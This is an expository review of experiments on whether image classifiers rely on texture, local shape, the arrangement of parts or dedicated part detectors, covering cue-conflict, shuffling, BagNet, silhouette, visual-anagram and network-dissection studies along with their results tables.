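Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the 2018 experiment can't separate reliance on texture from reliance on local shape. One reason is that its texture images also contain shapes. A "clock" texture is a photograph of many clocks, and style transfer can carry the curve of a dial into the new image along with the colours. The Gram matrix doesn't prevent this, because a filter in a later layer covers enough pixels to respond to a curve or a corner.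 Kim and colleagues found that how well networks recognised each class from its transferred texture correlated with how well they recognised it from silhouettes or edges, which suggests that the transferred texture included some shape.

Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole image, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022) had already tested the effect of this imbalance in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. On the 2018 images, a standard ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 21.4%. This rose to 66.3% when they replaced the background with white, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size. Halving an object's width leaves half its outline but only a quarter of its surface, so it removes more texture than shape. The white background also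 makes the outline stand out, which probably accounts for some of the increase. Still, the network went from a strong texture bias to a strong shape bias with no change to its weights, so the 22% depends partly on the pictures. Geirhos and colleagues had also seen a weaker texture bias in a control experiment with silhouettes cut out of texture images, although they thought those pictures were harder to interpret.

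The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have encouraged them to match outlines, especially when they were unsure. The participants who were told to ignore shape used the same kind of screen, so their results don't rule this out. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but it included no conflicting images, so it doesn't measure how much the icons mattered.

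Setting cues against each other also has a more basic problem. A network may classify an image by texture when the cues conflict because the texture is more conspicuous, yet rely mostly on shape in ordinary photographs.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues therefore leave out the conflict. They weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains.

- To disrupt shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of squares and shuffle them. In a 224-pixel image, a 3 × 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide, large enough to leave many ears and wheels whole, and they use it to suppress global shape. A 6 × 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide, which cut through the ears and wheels as well. They use it to suppress local shape.
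- To reduce texture, they apply a *bilateral filter*, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Nearby pixels of similar colour get the most weight. The filter smooths fur, where neighbouring colours are fairly similar, but mostly preserves the edge between a dark ear and a bright sky.
- To remove colour, they convert the photograph to greyscale.

The measure is *relative accuracy*, the accuracy on altered images divided by the accuracy on the originals. A network that gets 90% of the originals right and 45% of the altered images has a relative accuracy of 50%.

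The test set had 800 photographs, 50 for each of the 16 categories. Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, again for a fifth of a second. The results below are relative accuracies in per cent.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
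| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps about 80% of its accuracy without texture and 28% without local shape. One would hardly expect this of a network that mainly recognises textures. People also lose the most accuracy when the squares are small, but they keep 76%.

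The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% comes from training. Modern training lasts longer and alters the training images in more ways. An elaborate training recipe doesn't always help, since EfficientNet also had one and keeps only 24%. Transformers as a class don't score differently from CNNs either, because the plain ViT scores much like ConvNeXtV2 and the modern ResNet-50.

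A network that does not need texture may still represent it well. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared one CNN with three vision transformers on artificial textures. The transformers' internal representations were similar to one another, differed from the CNN's, and better predicted how well people recognised the textures.

### Medical and satellite images

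The 2018 images only work for everyday objects, since nobody can give a satellite photograph of farmland the outline of a cat. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the 2025 study, the project began as an attempt to compare models trained on everyday photographs with models trained on satellite images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five aerial or satellite collections. Some of these have few classes, so guessing alone can give a high accuracy. They corrected for this by subtracting the accuracy expected from chance:

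relative accuracy = (*A*(altered) − *A*(chance)) / (*A*(original) − *A*(chance))

In the medical collections, converting images to greyscale reduced accuracy the most overall, though it made no difference for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing away texture reduced accuracy moderately on images of tissue slides and blood cells but had little effect on those of retinas and skin lesions. Removing texture substantially reduced accuracy in all five satellite and aerial collections, and removing colour reduced it noticeably. Shuffling reduced accuracy less than it did for everyday photographs. This makes sense because classes such as farmland and housing consist largely of repeated patterns.

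Previous training also affects how much networks depend on these cues. Networks trained first on ImageNet and then on a satellite collection lost up to 20% less performance when texture or colour was removed than networks trained on the satellite images alone. Claims that CNNs rely on texture or on local shape are therefore incomplete unless they specify the images and the training.

### Artificial edges, chosen photographs and unequal treatments

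Shuffling a photograph also adds straight edges wherever two unrelated squares meet. To measure the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues copied a two-pixel-wide grid of boundaries from the shuffled photograph onto the original, leaving the rest of the original unchanged. They tested 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids, but not the 6 × 6 grid used in the main experiment. Relative accuracy for the two finer grids, in per cent, was as follows.

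| | 4 × 4, lines only | 4 × 4, shuffled | 8 × 8, lines only | 8 × 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80.9 | 54.8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87.0 | 83.7 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that the artificial edges don't explain the whole loss, but those edges may explain much of it for the ResNets. At 8 × 8, the lines alone account for 46 of the 93 points lost by the standard ResNet-50, and 45 of the 66 lost by the modern one. These losses are not due purely to artificial edges, because the lines also interrupt some real contours. ConvNeXtV2 gives the clearest result, because the lines barely affect it and it still loses about two thirds of its accuracy when the squares move.

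The choice of photographs is a second weakness. Burgert and colleagues took the images that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently and added some by hand for airplanes, knives and ovens, which had too few. Such photographs probably show the object clearly and contain several good cues, so a network that loses one can use the others. This may make the loss of texture look less harmful than it usually is. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy without texture was 62%, compared with 80% on the selected photographs, and without local shape it was 24%. Part of the drop in accuracy without texture must come from the harder task, because telling dog breeds apart takes finer detail than telling a dog from a clock. But removing local shape still reduced accuracy more than removing texture in 88% of classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local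 shape included corn, zebra, guacamole and stone wall.

The scoring rule exaggerates the gap between people and networks. A network's answer counted as correct only if the network gave it a probability above 0.5, a requirement people did not face. When Burgert and colleagues took each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50's score without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost level with people.

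A harder problem is that the treatments are not equally strong. Burgert and colleagues checked them with two measures of fine detail and two measures of how well the edges match those of the original photograph, all scaled so that the original scores 1. Shuffling on a 6 × 6 grid reduced the edge measures to 0.21 and 0.15. The bilateral filter, at almost the same setting as in the main experiment, reduced the detail measures only to 0.55 and 0.49. So the networks keep 80% of their accuracy after losing roughly half the texture, and 28% after losing most of the shape. A stronger filter would remove more texture, but it would also blur the contours. The results show that local shape matters a great deal to a standard ResNet-50, but they are weaker evidence that it matters more than texture.

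Kayyam (2026) defends the older view in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, and a central objection there is that the suppression method removes cues incompletely. Kayyam trained small networks to tell squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so either shape or texture was enough for a perfect score. When the test images swapped the textures, the networks followed the texture. This doesn't contradict the suppression results, since a network can follow texture when the cues conflict and still need local shape to recognise a real photograph. Kayyam attributes the texture bias to the architecture of CNNs, particularly their small filters and their use of pooling, which discards exact positions. But in the same experiment a plain network with no convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. The stimuli may be the cause. Wolff and Wolff found with similar artificial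 images that a CNN's preference followed the number of pixels a cue occupied, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour.

Kim and colleagues avoid both conflict and suppression by showing each cue on its own. They use ten classes that people recognise by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as brain coral. For each image they rank the model's scores for all 1,000 classes, then average 1/rank of the correct class, so that second place earns 0.5. Texture accounted for 0.49 of a standard ResNet-50's total, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. They chose the classes so that both cues would be easy to recognise, which partly explains a figure near one half. The result is still consistent with Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that the strong texture bias reported in 2018 depended on the test images.

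### From local shape to parts

There would be little reason to look for part detectors in a network that relied only on texture, because fur looks much the same on an animal's leg and back. But the contours of an ear or a wheel belong to a particular part, so a network that depends on them must have some internal response to them, and that response could be a part detector.

The drop in accuracy on shuffled images could also have a cause other than the loss of parts. The squares follow a fixed grid, so a 37-pixel square may contain a whole ear in one photograph and a strip of cheek in another. When accuracy falls, the network has lost contours of roughly that size, but those contours may be smaller than a part, such as the tip of an ear, or run across two parts, such as the corner where the beak meets the face. Some of the drop may also come from disrupting the layout of the whole object,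 which the 6 × 6 grid does more than the 3 × 3 grid.

Like the tests with the flower and the relocated red, shuffling separates Classifier 1 from the other two classifiers of the red-winged bird, but does not separate Classifier 2 from Classifier 3. Suppose the squares are small enough to cut through the red patch. Shuffling them hardly affects Classifier 1, which only counts red. Classifier 2's detector switches off because the patch has lost its border of wing feathers, so the classifier outputs "plain". Classifier 3 still groups the red pieces, but it also outputs "plain" because they no longer lie on the wing.

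## Testing whether the arrangement of parts matters

The *configuration* of an object is the spatial arrangement of its parts. Shuffling a photograph in small squares disturbs the configuration but also cuts through the parts. A cleaner test moves the parts and leaves them whole. In a photograph of the red-winged bird, an experimenter could swap a large square containing the red patch and its border of wing feathers with an equal square of tail. Classifier 1 counts as much red as before, and Classifier 2's detector still finds red bordered by wing feathers, so both output "red-winged". Classifier 3 finds a red group on the tail and outputs "plain". This is the first change to the photographs that gives Classifiers 2 and 3 different outputs.

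Before asking whether real networks use arrangement, it helps to know how well a network can do without it.

### Classifying an image one patch at a time

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that cannot use the arrangement of parts beyond a short distance. Their *BagNets* revive an older method, the bag of features, which counts how often each of a set of small visual patterns occurs in an image and classifies the image from the counts. This is like guessing a document's subject from its word counts, ignoring word order. The best older systems placed the correct ImageNet class among their top five answers for up to 75% of images.

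A BagNet is a ResNet-50 with smaller receptive fields. The ordinary network takes in larger and larger areas by stacking 3 × 3 filters. Brendel and Bethge replaced most of these with 1 × 1 filters, which cover a single position and so don't widen the field. Each unit in the last convolutional layer then depends on a square of only 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, depending on the version. From there the calculation is simple:

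1. For each patch *p*, the network computes a vector *f*(*p*) of 2,048 numbers.
2. It multiplies this vector by a set of weights *w*꜀ for each class *c*, which gives the patch's evidence for that class.
3. It averages the evidence over all *N* patches and applies softmax.

Apart from a constant, the score for class *c* is therefore

score(*c*) = (1/*N*) Σₚ *w*꜀ · *f*(*p*)

The formula doesn't include the positions of the patches, so moving them around without changing their contents would leave every score the same. The formula also splits each score exactly into contributions from individual patches, so a BagNet provides its own heat map.

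The correct class was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of images with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The 17-pixel result is about the same as AlexNet's, the 2012 network that made deep learning the standard method in computer vision. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* reports the top-1 accuracies, which count only the network's first answer.

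| Patch width | Share of a 224 × 224 image in one patch | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels | 0.2% | 41.4% |
| 17 pixels | 0.6% | 55.1% |
| 33 pixels | 2.2% | 61.3% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, 15 points more than the largest BagNet. This gap is a rough estimate of what the network gains by using image regions wider than 33 pixels, although the BagNet's smaller filters also give it fewer weights. Some of the gain may come from longer contours and larger parts, with the layout of the parts contributing less. A network can classify most ImageNet photographs correctly without using the location of anything in them, so high accuracy on ImageNet is not evidence that a network uses the arrangement of parts.

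### Parts without arrangement

A BagNet could still have part detectors, because a 33-pixel patch can hold a whole beak. When Brendel and Bethge looked for the patches with the most evidence for "flamingo", they found beaks, which made flamingos easy to confuse with storks. That evidence could come from a beak detector or from a few units that respond to a curve and a colour. Averaging the patches discards the beak's location but doesn't affect how the network recognises it. Classifier 2 is close to a BagNet, but it takes the strongest match in the image instead of an average.

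Other classes depended on stranger cues. The best patches for "tench", a large fish, showed fingers against a greenish background, because people who catch a tench often hold it up for a photograph. For "groom", they showed the place where a suit meets a neck. That cue does involve an arrangement, with the collar below and skin above, but it fits inside a single patch.

Because a BagNet adds up its evidence, a wheel counts the same whatever surrounds it. Brendel and Bethge point out that an image of five separate wheels would give such a model more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a bicycle. They turned this property into a test for ordinary networks. Suppose masking the front wheel lowers the bicycle score by 2 and masking the rear wheel lowers it by 3. In a BagNet, masking both must lower it by 5, provided the masks are further apart than the width of a patch. In general, if *S*(*x*)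 is the score for image *x* and δ₁, δ₂, … are the separate changes,

*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* + Σᵢ δᵢ) = Σᵢ [*S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* + δᵢ)]

Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image with evenly spaced squares, first one at a time and then all together, and correlated the sum of the individual effects on the network's output with the combined effect. In VGG-16, a CNN from 2014, the effects were close to additive when the squares were more than 30 pixels apart. They were less additive in deeper and more accurate networks.

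This makes VGG-16 look much like a BagNet, but the departures from additivity in deeper networks don't necessarily mean that they use arrangement. For example, the class score for the bird with a red mark on each wing is the larger of two responses, so covering either mark alone doesn't lower the score, but covering both lowers it by 7. These effects are far from additive, yet the rule doesn't depend on where the marks are and would work just as well if they were on the feet.

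In a second comparison, Brendel and Bethge scrambled the images with a texture-synthesis program. It makes a new image with nearly the same Gram matrices as the original, which keeps the local statistics but loses the layout. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the task much harder. However, the program matches statistics of a network's own activations, so these images favour the network over people. The program also fails for ResNets and DenseNets (another family of CNNs), and Brendel and Bethge note that nobody fully understands why.

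They also used the BagNets' heat maps to decide which parts of an image to hide from other networks. They hid the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 × 8 pixels, about 13% of the image, and measured each network's average probability for its leading class. VGG-16's fell to 0.15 when the squares were ranked by the 17-pixel BagNet's map, but only to 0.37 when they were ranked by a gradient saliency map computed on VGG-16 itself. For DenseNet-169 the figures were 0.33 and 0.59. Ordinary networks evidently depend on many of the same small patches as BagNets, though they may also use the arrangement of those patches.

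### Silhouettes with the parts in the wrong places

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested arrangement more directly in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They took black silhouettes of a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin, all of which VGG-19 recognised, and altered them in two ways. In one set they rearranged the parts of each object, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. In the other they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a sawtooth edge.

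Two groups of ten students wrote down what each silhouette was. One group saw the rearranged set and the other saw the jagged set, each mixed with 24 ordinary silhouettes. VGG-19 counted as correct if the right label was among its top five.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19 | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Jagged outline | 0 of 6 | 91.7% | 96.7% |

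People failed on the rearranged silhouettes, while the network, VGG-19, failed on the jagged ones. VGG-19 missed only the shirt among the rearranged silhouettes, and its top five labels for that image included "sweatshirt". On the jagged silhouettes, it ranked the correct label 96th on average. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks use local features of the outline and have no access to global shape.

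The researchers used only six silhouettes, and they chose ones that the network already recognised. The sawtooth edge removed the local contours, but it also seems to have acted as a cue for fur, since VGG-19 often answered with a curly-haired or wiry dog, such as a poodle or a Scotch terrier. A network with some sensitivity to global shape might still have failed to recognise the camel because the edge so strongly suggested a dog.

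Part of the difference between people and VGG-19 may also be that people declined to call rearranged camel parts a camel, an option VGG-19 didn't have. Every participant remarked that the rearranged figures were not real examples of the objects, though some had clearly recognised parts. One described the violin as "pieces of a broken guitar". With unlimited time, 80% of participants named the violin and none named the hammer.

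The pieces rearranged in the experiment were object parts. A network that detected a hammer's head and handle separately, and ignored how they fit together, would still recognize the hammer with its parts rearranged. So would a network that responded to short stretches of curve. The experiment is evidence against VGG-19 using layout, but it does not distinguish between these two possibilities.

Baker and James Elder followed this up in 2022 with *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*. They cut animal silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half from left to right and rejoined the halves. This preserves nearly all of the outline, but the legs now face the wrong way for the head. The published data, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception* (Baker, 2022), cover whole figures, fragmented figures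 and these wrongly joined ones, called "Frankensteins". According to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, the Frankensteins confused people but not the networks. YFile, the news site of Elder's university, York in Toronto, presented the finding as a danger for real-world uses of AI.

*Visual Anagrams* raises two objections to the method. Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in configuration. Both silhouette studies are now mainly of historical interest, because CNNs trained on labelled photographs dominated the field at the time. Baker and colleagues themselves named a further difficulty in 2018, the "latency problem". A network may hold information about shape that other cues usually outweigh, so its failure to use that information in one test doesn't prove it is missing. To avoid this problem,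 a test has to make arrangement the only cue available.

### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

The object-anagram test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* tests whether the arrangement of parts matters by using pairs of pictures made from the same pieces. For example, sixteen square pieces in a 4 × 4 grid form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. The 72 pairs (144 pictures) cover nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

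The researchers generated the pictures with a *diffusion model*, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a text prompt. At each step, the model made two predictions of the noise to remove, one for the pieces in the first order with a prompt for a wolf, and one for the pieces in the second order with a prompt for an elephant. The researchers put the second prediction back into the first order and combined the two. After many steps, the picture looked like a wolf in the first order and an elephant in the second. All the prompts asked for a painting in simple black paint on a grey background, so surface appearance gives little help in telling the animals apart.

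The *Configural Shape Score* is the share of pairs in which the model names both pictures correctly:

CSS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ 𝟙[*f*(*x*ᵢ¹) = *y*ᵢ¹ and *f*(*x*ᵢ²) = *y*ᵢ²]

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *x*ᵢ¹ and *x*ᵢ² are the two pictures in pair *i*, *y*ᵢ¹ and *y*ᵢ² are their correct labels, and *f* gives the model's answer. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A model that guesses at random among nine animals gets both pictures in a pair right with probability 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%.

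A model that does not use the order of the pieces must score exactly zero on this test. Its score for each animal depends only on which pieces are present, and both pictures in a pair contain the same sixteen. If it gives the first picture 5 points for wolf and 3 for elephant, it gives the second the same points and classifies both as wolf. The test gives credit only when both pictures in a pair are classified correctly, because such a model could still be right on about half of the single pictures.

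BagNets come close to this ideal case. Their patches are small enough to fit inside the 64-pixel pieces, but some lie across the joins, where the content depends on which pieces are neighbours. The researchers also cropped each picture from 256 pixels to 224, which trims the outer pieces. One passage of the study mentions rotating the pieces too, and a rotated piece would no longer be the same input to a network. These departures hardly helped the BagNets. Those with 9-, 17- and 33-pixel patches scored 2.78%, 1.38% and 5.5%, which corresponds to two, one and four pairs out of 72.

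Doshi and colleagues take the BagNet scores as evidence that a model can't pass the test by "border hacking", which means using the features that appear where two pieces meet. The scores are convincing evidence for features up to 33 pixels wide, but weak evidence for larger ones. Four adjoining pieces may form a wolf's head 80 or 100 pixels across, and a network that detects wolf heads could name the wolf while ignoring the rest of the layout. Passing the test therefore requires sensitivity to arrangement over distances greater than 33 pixels, but not necessarily across the whole animal.

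### Which networks pass

Scores varied widely among the 86 trained models in the study, and the best scored nearly as high as people who saw each picture for three quarters of a second. Three vision transformers of similar size illustrate the range.

| Model | Trained on | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct, of 72 | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Images with class labels | 76.35% | 17 | 23.61% |
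| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 84.1% | 44 | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 74.96% | 56 | 77.78% |

The supervised ViT and SigLIP differ by 54 points, but they have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy and both are transformers with 16-pixel patches, so neither accuracy nor basic design can explain the difference. A standard ResNet-50 scored 16.67%. These results rule out the general claim that vision networks are insensitive to configuration, though the silhouette studies had made it plausible for the networks of their time.

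The cause of the difference is less clear. Doshi and colleagues credit the training objectives, which were self-supervision for DINOv2 and matching images to text for SigLIP. But the models were also trained on different collections of images, and the study obtained their answers differently. The supervised ViT gave scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes, which the researchers reduced to nine by taking the highest score among the classes for each animal. SigLIP compared each picture with written descriptions of the categories. A model that has learned to match text to all kinds of images may also be better at recognising black paintings of animals.

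A model can therefore score low because it ignores arrangement or because it recognises paintings poorly however the pieces are arranged. Poor recognition lowers the score even more because a model is credited only when it gets both pictures in a pair right. If a model's successes on the two pictures were independent, a score of 23.61% would mean it got 49% of single pictures right, and a score of 77.78% would mean it got 88% right. A high score is easier to interpret, because a model can't give two different answers for the same pieces just by recognising the pictures' style.

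To help explain the low scores, Doshi and colleagues compared the models' activations for three kinds of picture pairs, with 60 pairs of each kind: the same pieces showing different animals, different pieces showing different animals, and different pieces showing the same animal. They used cosine similarity, which is high when two activation vectors point in nearly the same direction. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces remained the most similar through to the last layer, even though they showed different animals. In EVA-CLIP G/14, a large transformer trained on images and text that scored 77.78%, shared pieces dominated the early layers, but by the late layers two different pictures of a wolf were more similar than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. ResNet-50's low score therefore appears to reflect a representation dominated by the pieces, and not only an unfamiliar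 style of painting. Across the models, those with higher scores tended to have last layers influenced less by the pieces (*r* = −0.70) and more by the animal category (*r* = 0.80).

The Configural Shape Score only partly overlaps with shape bias, the measure from the cue-conflict experiments. Their correlation across models was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variance in the other. Three methods greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score: training on repainted photographs, training on images altered to fool the network, and keeping only the strongest activations in each layer. These methods seem to reduce the network's use of texture without teaching it how the parts of an object fit together.

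### Limiting how far attention can reach

In a vision transformer, patch tokens exchange information only through self-attention, so an experimenter can control how far apart two tokens can be and still exchange information. Doshi and colleagues did this with DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide. They restricted the patch tokens' attention in one layer at a time, either to tokens within a radius of one or two patches ("attend inside") or to tokens beyond that radius ("attend outside"). They measured the radius in Manhattan distance, which counts horizontal and vertical steps across the grid. The class token, from which the network computes its answer, could still draw on every patch.

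Restricting attention to nearby patches in the middle layers changed the class token substantially and sharply lowered the Configural Shape Score. The same restriction had a smaller effect in early or late layers. Blocking attention to nearby patches made little or no difference in any layer. Local attention was less disruptive in the supervised ViT-B/16, as expected of a network that uses distant context less.

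The class token could still collect information from the whole image, so the loss must come from the patch tokens, which had missed one round of exchange with distant tokens. Apparently, the patch tokens need to contain information about their surroundings before the class token collects information from them.

Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond two patches are both necessary and sufficient for the score. But for a token in the middle of the grid, a radius of two covers only 13 patches, including the token's own, and leaves out 243. "Attend inside" therefore removes about 95% of the patches the token could draw on, while "attend outside" removes about 5%. Local attention may have lowered the score more because it removed far more information, regardless of distance. Allowing each token to draw on 13 patches scattered across the image would be a fairer comparison. Some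 of the "long-range" interactions are also fairly short, since a patch three steps away is only 42 pixels away and can belong to the same 64-pixel piece of the anagram.

*When Models See Wholes*, a later conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), describes a way to separate information about a patch's position from information about its content. In models with high anagram scores, the positional information stayed intact into the deeper layers, while the content information increasingly reflected the context. Removing the influence of context in the middle layers again made the score collapse. If this holds up, these models keep track of each patch's position and its relation to the other patches, both of which a BagNet discards by averaging.

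### Arrangement without separate parts

A network can be sensitive to arrangement without having an internal state for any part. For example, a fourth classifier for the red-winged bird could work by matching whole pictures in a world where every bird sits in the same pose against the same background. Classifier 4 stores one picture of a red-winged bird, compares each photograph with it square by square, and outputs "red-winged" if at least 194 of the 196 squares match. A plain bird differs only in the four squares of the patch, so 192 squares match and the output is "plain". If a 16-square piece of wing containing the patch is swapped with 16 squares of tail on a red-winged bird, at most 164 squares match, so the output is also "plain".

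Classifier 4 gives the same output as Classifier 3 for this swap, and also for the flower, the relocated red and the masked patch, but it only counts matching squares. It has no entry or detector for the wing patch, and nothing that groups the patch's four squares together. A real network is unlikely to work so crudely, but it could pass the anagram test with something similar, such as a stored outline of a whole wolf that tolerates some change of pose.

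Indifference to arrangement also does not mean that a network lacks separate states for parts. VGG-19 could in principle have recognised the rearranged camel in the same way as the version of Classifier 3 that groups the red squares but ignores their position.

A high anagram score shows that some state in the network depends on the relative positions of separate regions. A network needs this ability to group patches into parts, because a single patch doesn't contain enough information to determine which other patches belong with it. But a network could use the same ability to recognize a whole animal without representing its ear or leg as a separate part. *Visual Anagrams* lists among its limitations that the test concerns the configuration of whole objects and does not directly examine how a model builds them from parts.

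The pieces in the test are also grid squares, which do not correspond to fixed parts. The same dark curve may be the edge of an ear in the wolf and the edge of a foot in the elephant. A network that represents parts would have to assign the curve to an ear in one picture and to a foot in the other, and because the pixels are identical, it could do so only by using the neighbouring pieces. Its "ear" state would then depend heavily on context, while the working definition requires a part's state to depend on the part's own pixels. The exchange of information between pieces that lets a transformer solve the anagram can therefore make it harder to tell whether a token's "ear" state comes from the ear or from the rest of the wolf.

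## Looking for a part detector inside the network

A network can pass the anagram test without having a separate state for an ear or a leg, so finding such a state requires examining the activations. A part detector has to respond to one part across many images and to little else, and the second condition is harder to check. A unit that responds to every wheel in a set of photographs may also respond to plates, clocks and eyes, in which case it detects round things.

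The usual candidate for a part detector in a CNN is a whole filter. Its responses at every position in a photograph form a map. If the filter detects wheels, the map should have high values wherever there is a wheel and low values elsewhere.

### Measuring overlap with a labelled part

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this comparison into a routine:

1. Run the network on photographs in which people have outlined and named parts, and record the filter's activation at every position.
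2. Find the threshold that only the strongest 0.5% of the filter's activations exceed, over the whole collection.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the outlines for each label, and give the filter the label that fits best.

*Intersection over union*, or IoU, measures how well the filter matches the label. It is the area that both cover divided by the area that at least one covers, with each area summed over all the images. Here is an invented example for a filter that may detect wheels. The cat has labelled parts, but no wheel.

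| Photograph | Pixels where filter is active | Pixels labelled "wheel" | Shared | Covered by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 900 | 2,000 | 800 | 2,100 |
| Car | 600 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Cat | 500 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1,200 | 3,800 |

The IoU is 1,200 / 3,800, or about 0.32. The filter covers 40% of the wheel area, and 60% of its active area is on a wheel.

Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04, a very low bar. With the same totals, an overlap of 193 pixels would be enough, even though more than 90% of the filter's active area would lie outside the wheels. That is still better than chance, since active pixels scattered at random over three 224 × 224 photographs would share only about 40 with the wheels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the cut-off is unexplained and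 that even the best examples reach an IoU of only 30%. The 0.5% rule partly explains the low scores. If a part covers 5% of all pixels, a filter active on 0.5% of them can't score above 0.1, even if every active pixel falls on the part. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. So 0.04 is reasonable for comparing networks, but far too loose to show that a particular filter detects wheels.

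Human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, compared with 91% of labels written by other people.

Another of their experiments tested whether single filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do. They replaced the 256 filters of that layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that loses no information. The number of different concepts with a matching filter fell by 80%. Training evidently lines up some concepts with individual filters. But a network that undid the rotation in its next layer would produce exactly the same outputs as the original, so accuracy doesn't depend on having such filters.

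### How many parts have a filter

Zeiler and Fergus, among others, had linked filters to parts after looking at a few images. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) tested this link quantitatively in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* They tested an AlexNet, trained first on ImageNet and then to detect objects, on PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs with outlined parts. They drew a box around each outline, merged labels such as left and right wheel, and dropped tiny or rare parts, which left 105 parts from 16 kinds of object.

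Every local peak in a filter's map counted as a detection. The receptive field of a filter in the last convolutional layer covers most of the object, so the box for a peak over a cat's ear surrounds most of the cat. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained a regression for each pair of filter and part to move and resize the box. A detection was correct if the adjusted box and the true box had an IoU of at least 0.4.

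They scored each filter by *average precision*, which ranks the filter's detections from strongest to weakest and averages the share that are correct as more of the real parts are found. A score of 100 means the filter found every real part before its first false alarm.

The setup also made part detectors easier to find in other ways. The network's input was only the area inside the correct object's bounding box, in photographs from its training set, and a search program chose the best combination of filters for each part. Even so, the number of parts with a detector in the last convolutional layer depended heavily on the test.

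| Test | Parts that passed, of 105 |
|---|---|
| Average precision above 30 | 34 |
| More than half the instances found, ignoring false alarms | 71 |
| Human annotators named the part from the strongest activations | 59 |

The gap between 34 and 71 is due to filters that respond to the part but also to many other things. Larger parts tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score. A horse's torso scored 72.3 and a cat's head 59.1, while a horse's ear scored 6.6 and a person's foot 2.6.

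Even 34 may be too many, because for the largest parts a score above 30 is weak evidence of a detector. A first-layer filter in AlexNet covers only 11 × 11 pixels, far too small an area to recognise a torso, yet the best one scored 48.7 for "horse torso". The regression had learned to enlarge the box, and in a photograph cropped to the horse, a large box near the middle usually fits the torso. This objection doesn't apply to a cat's head, for which the best first-layer filter scored 16.8 and the best fifth-layer filter 53.9.

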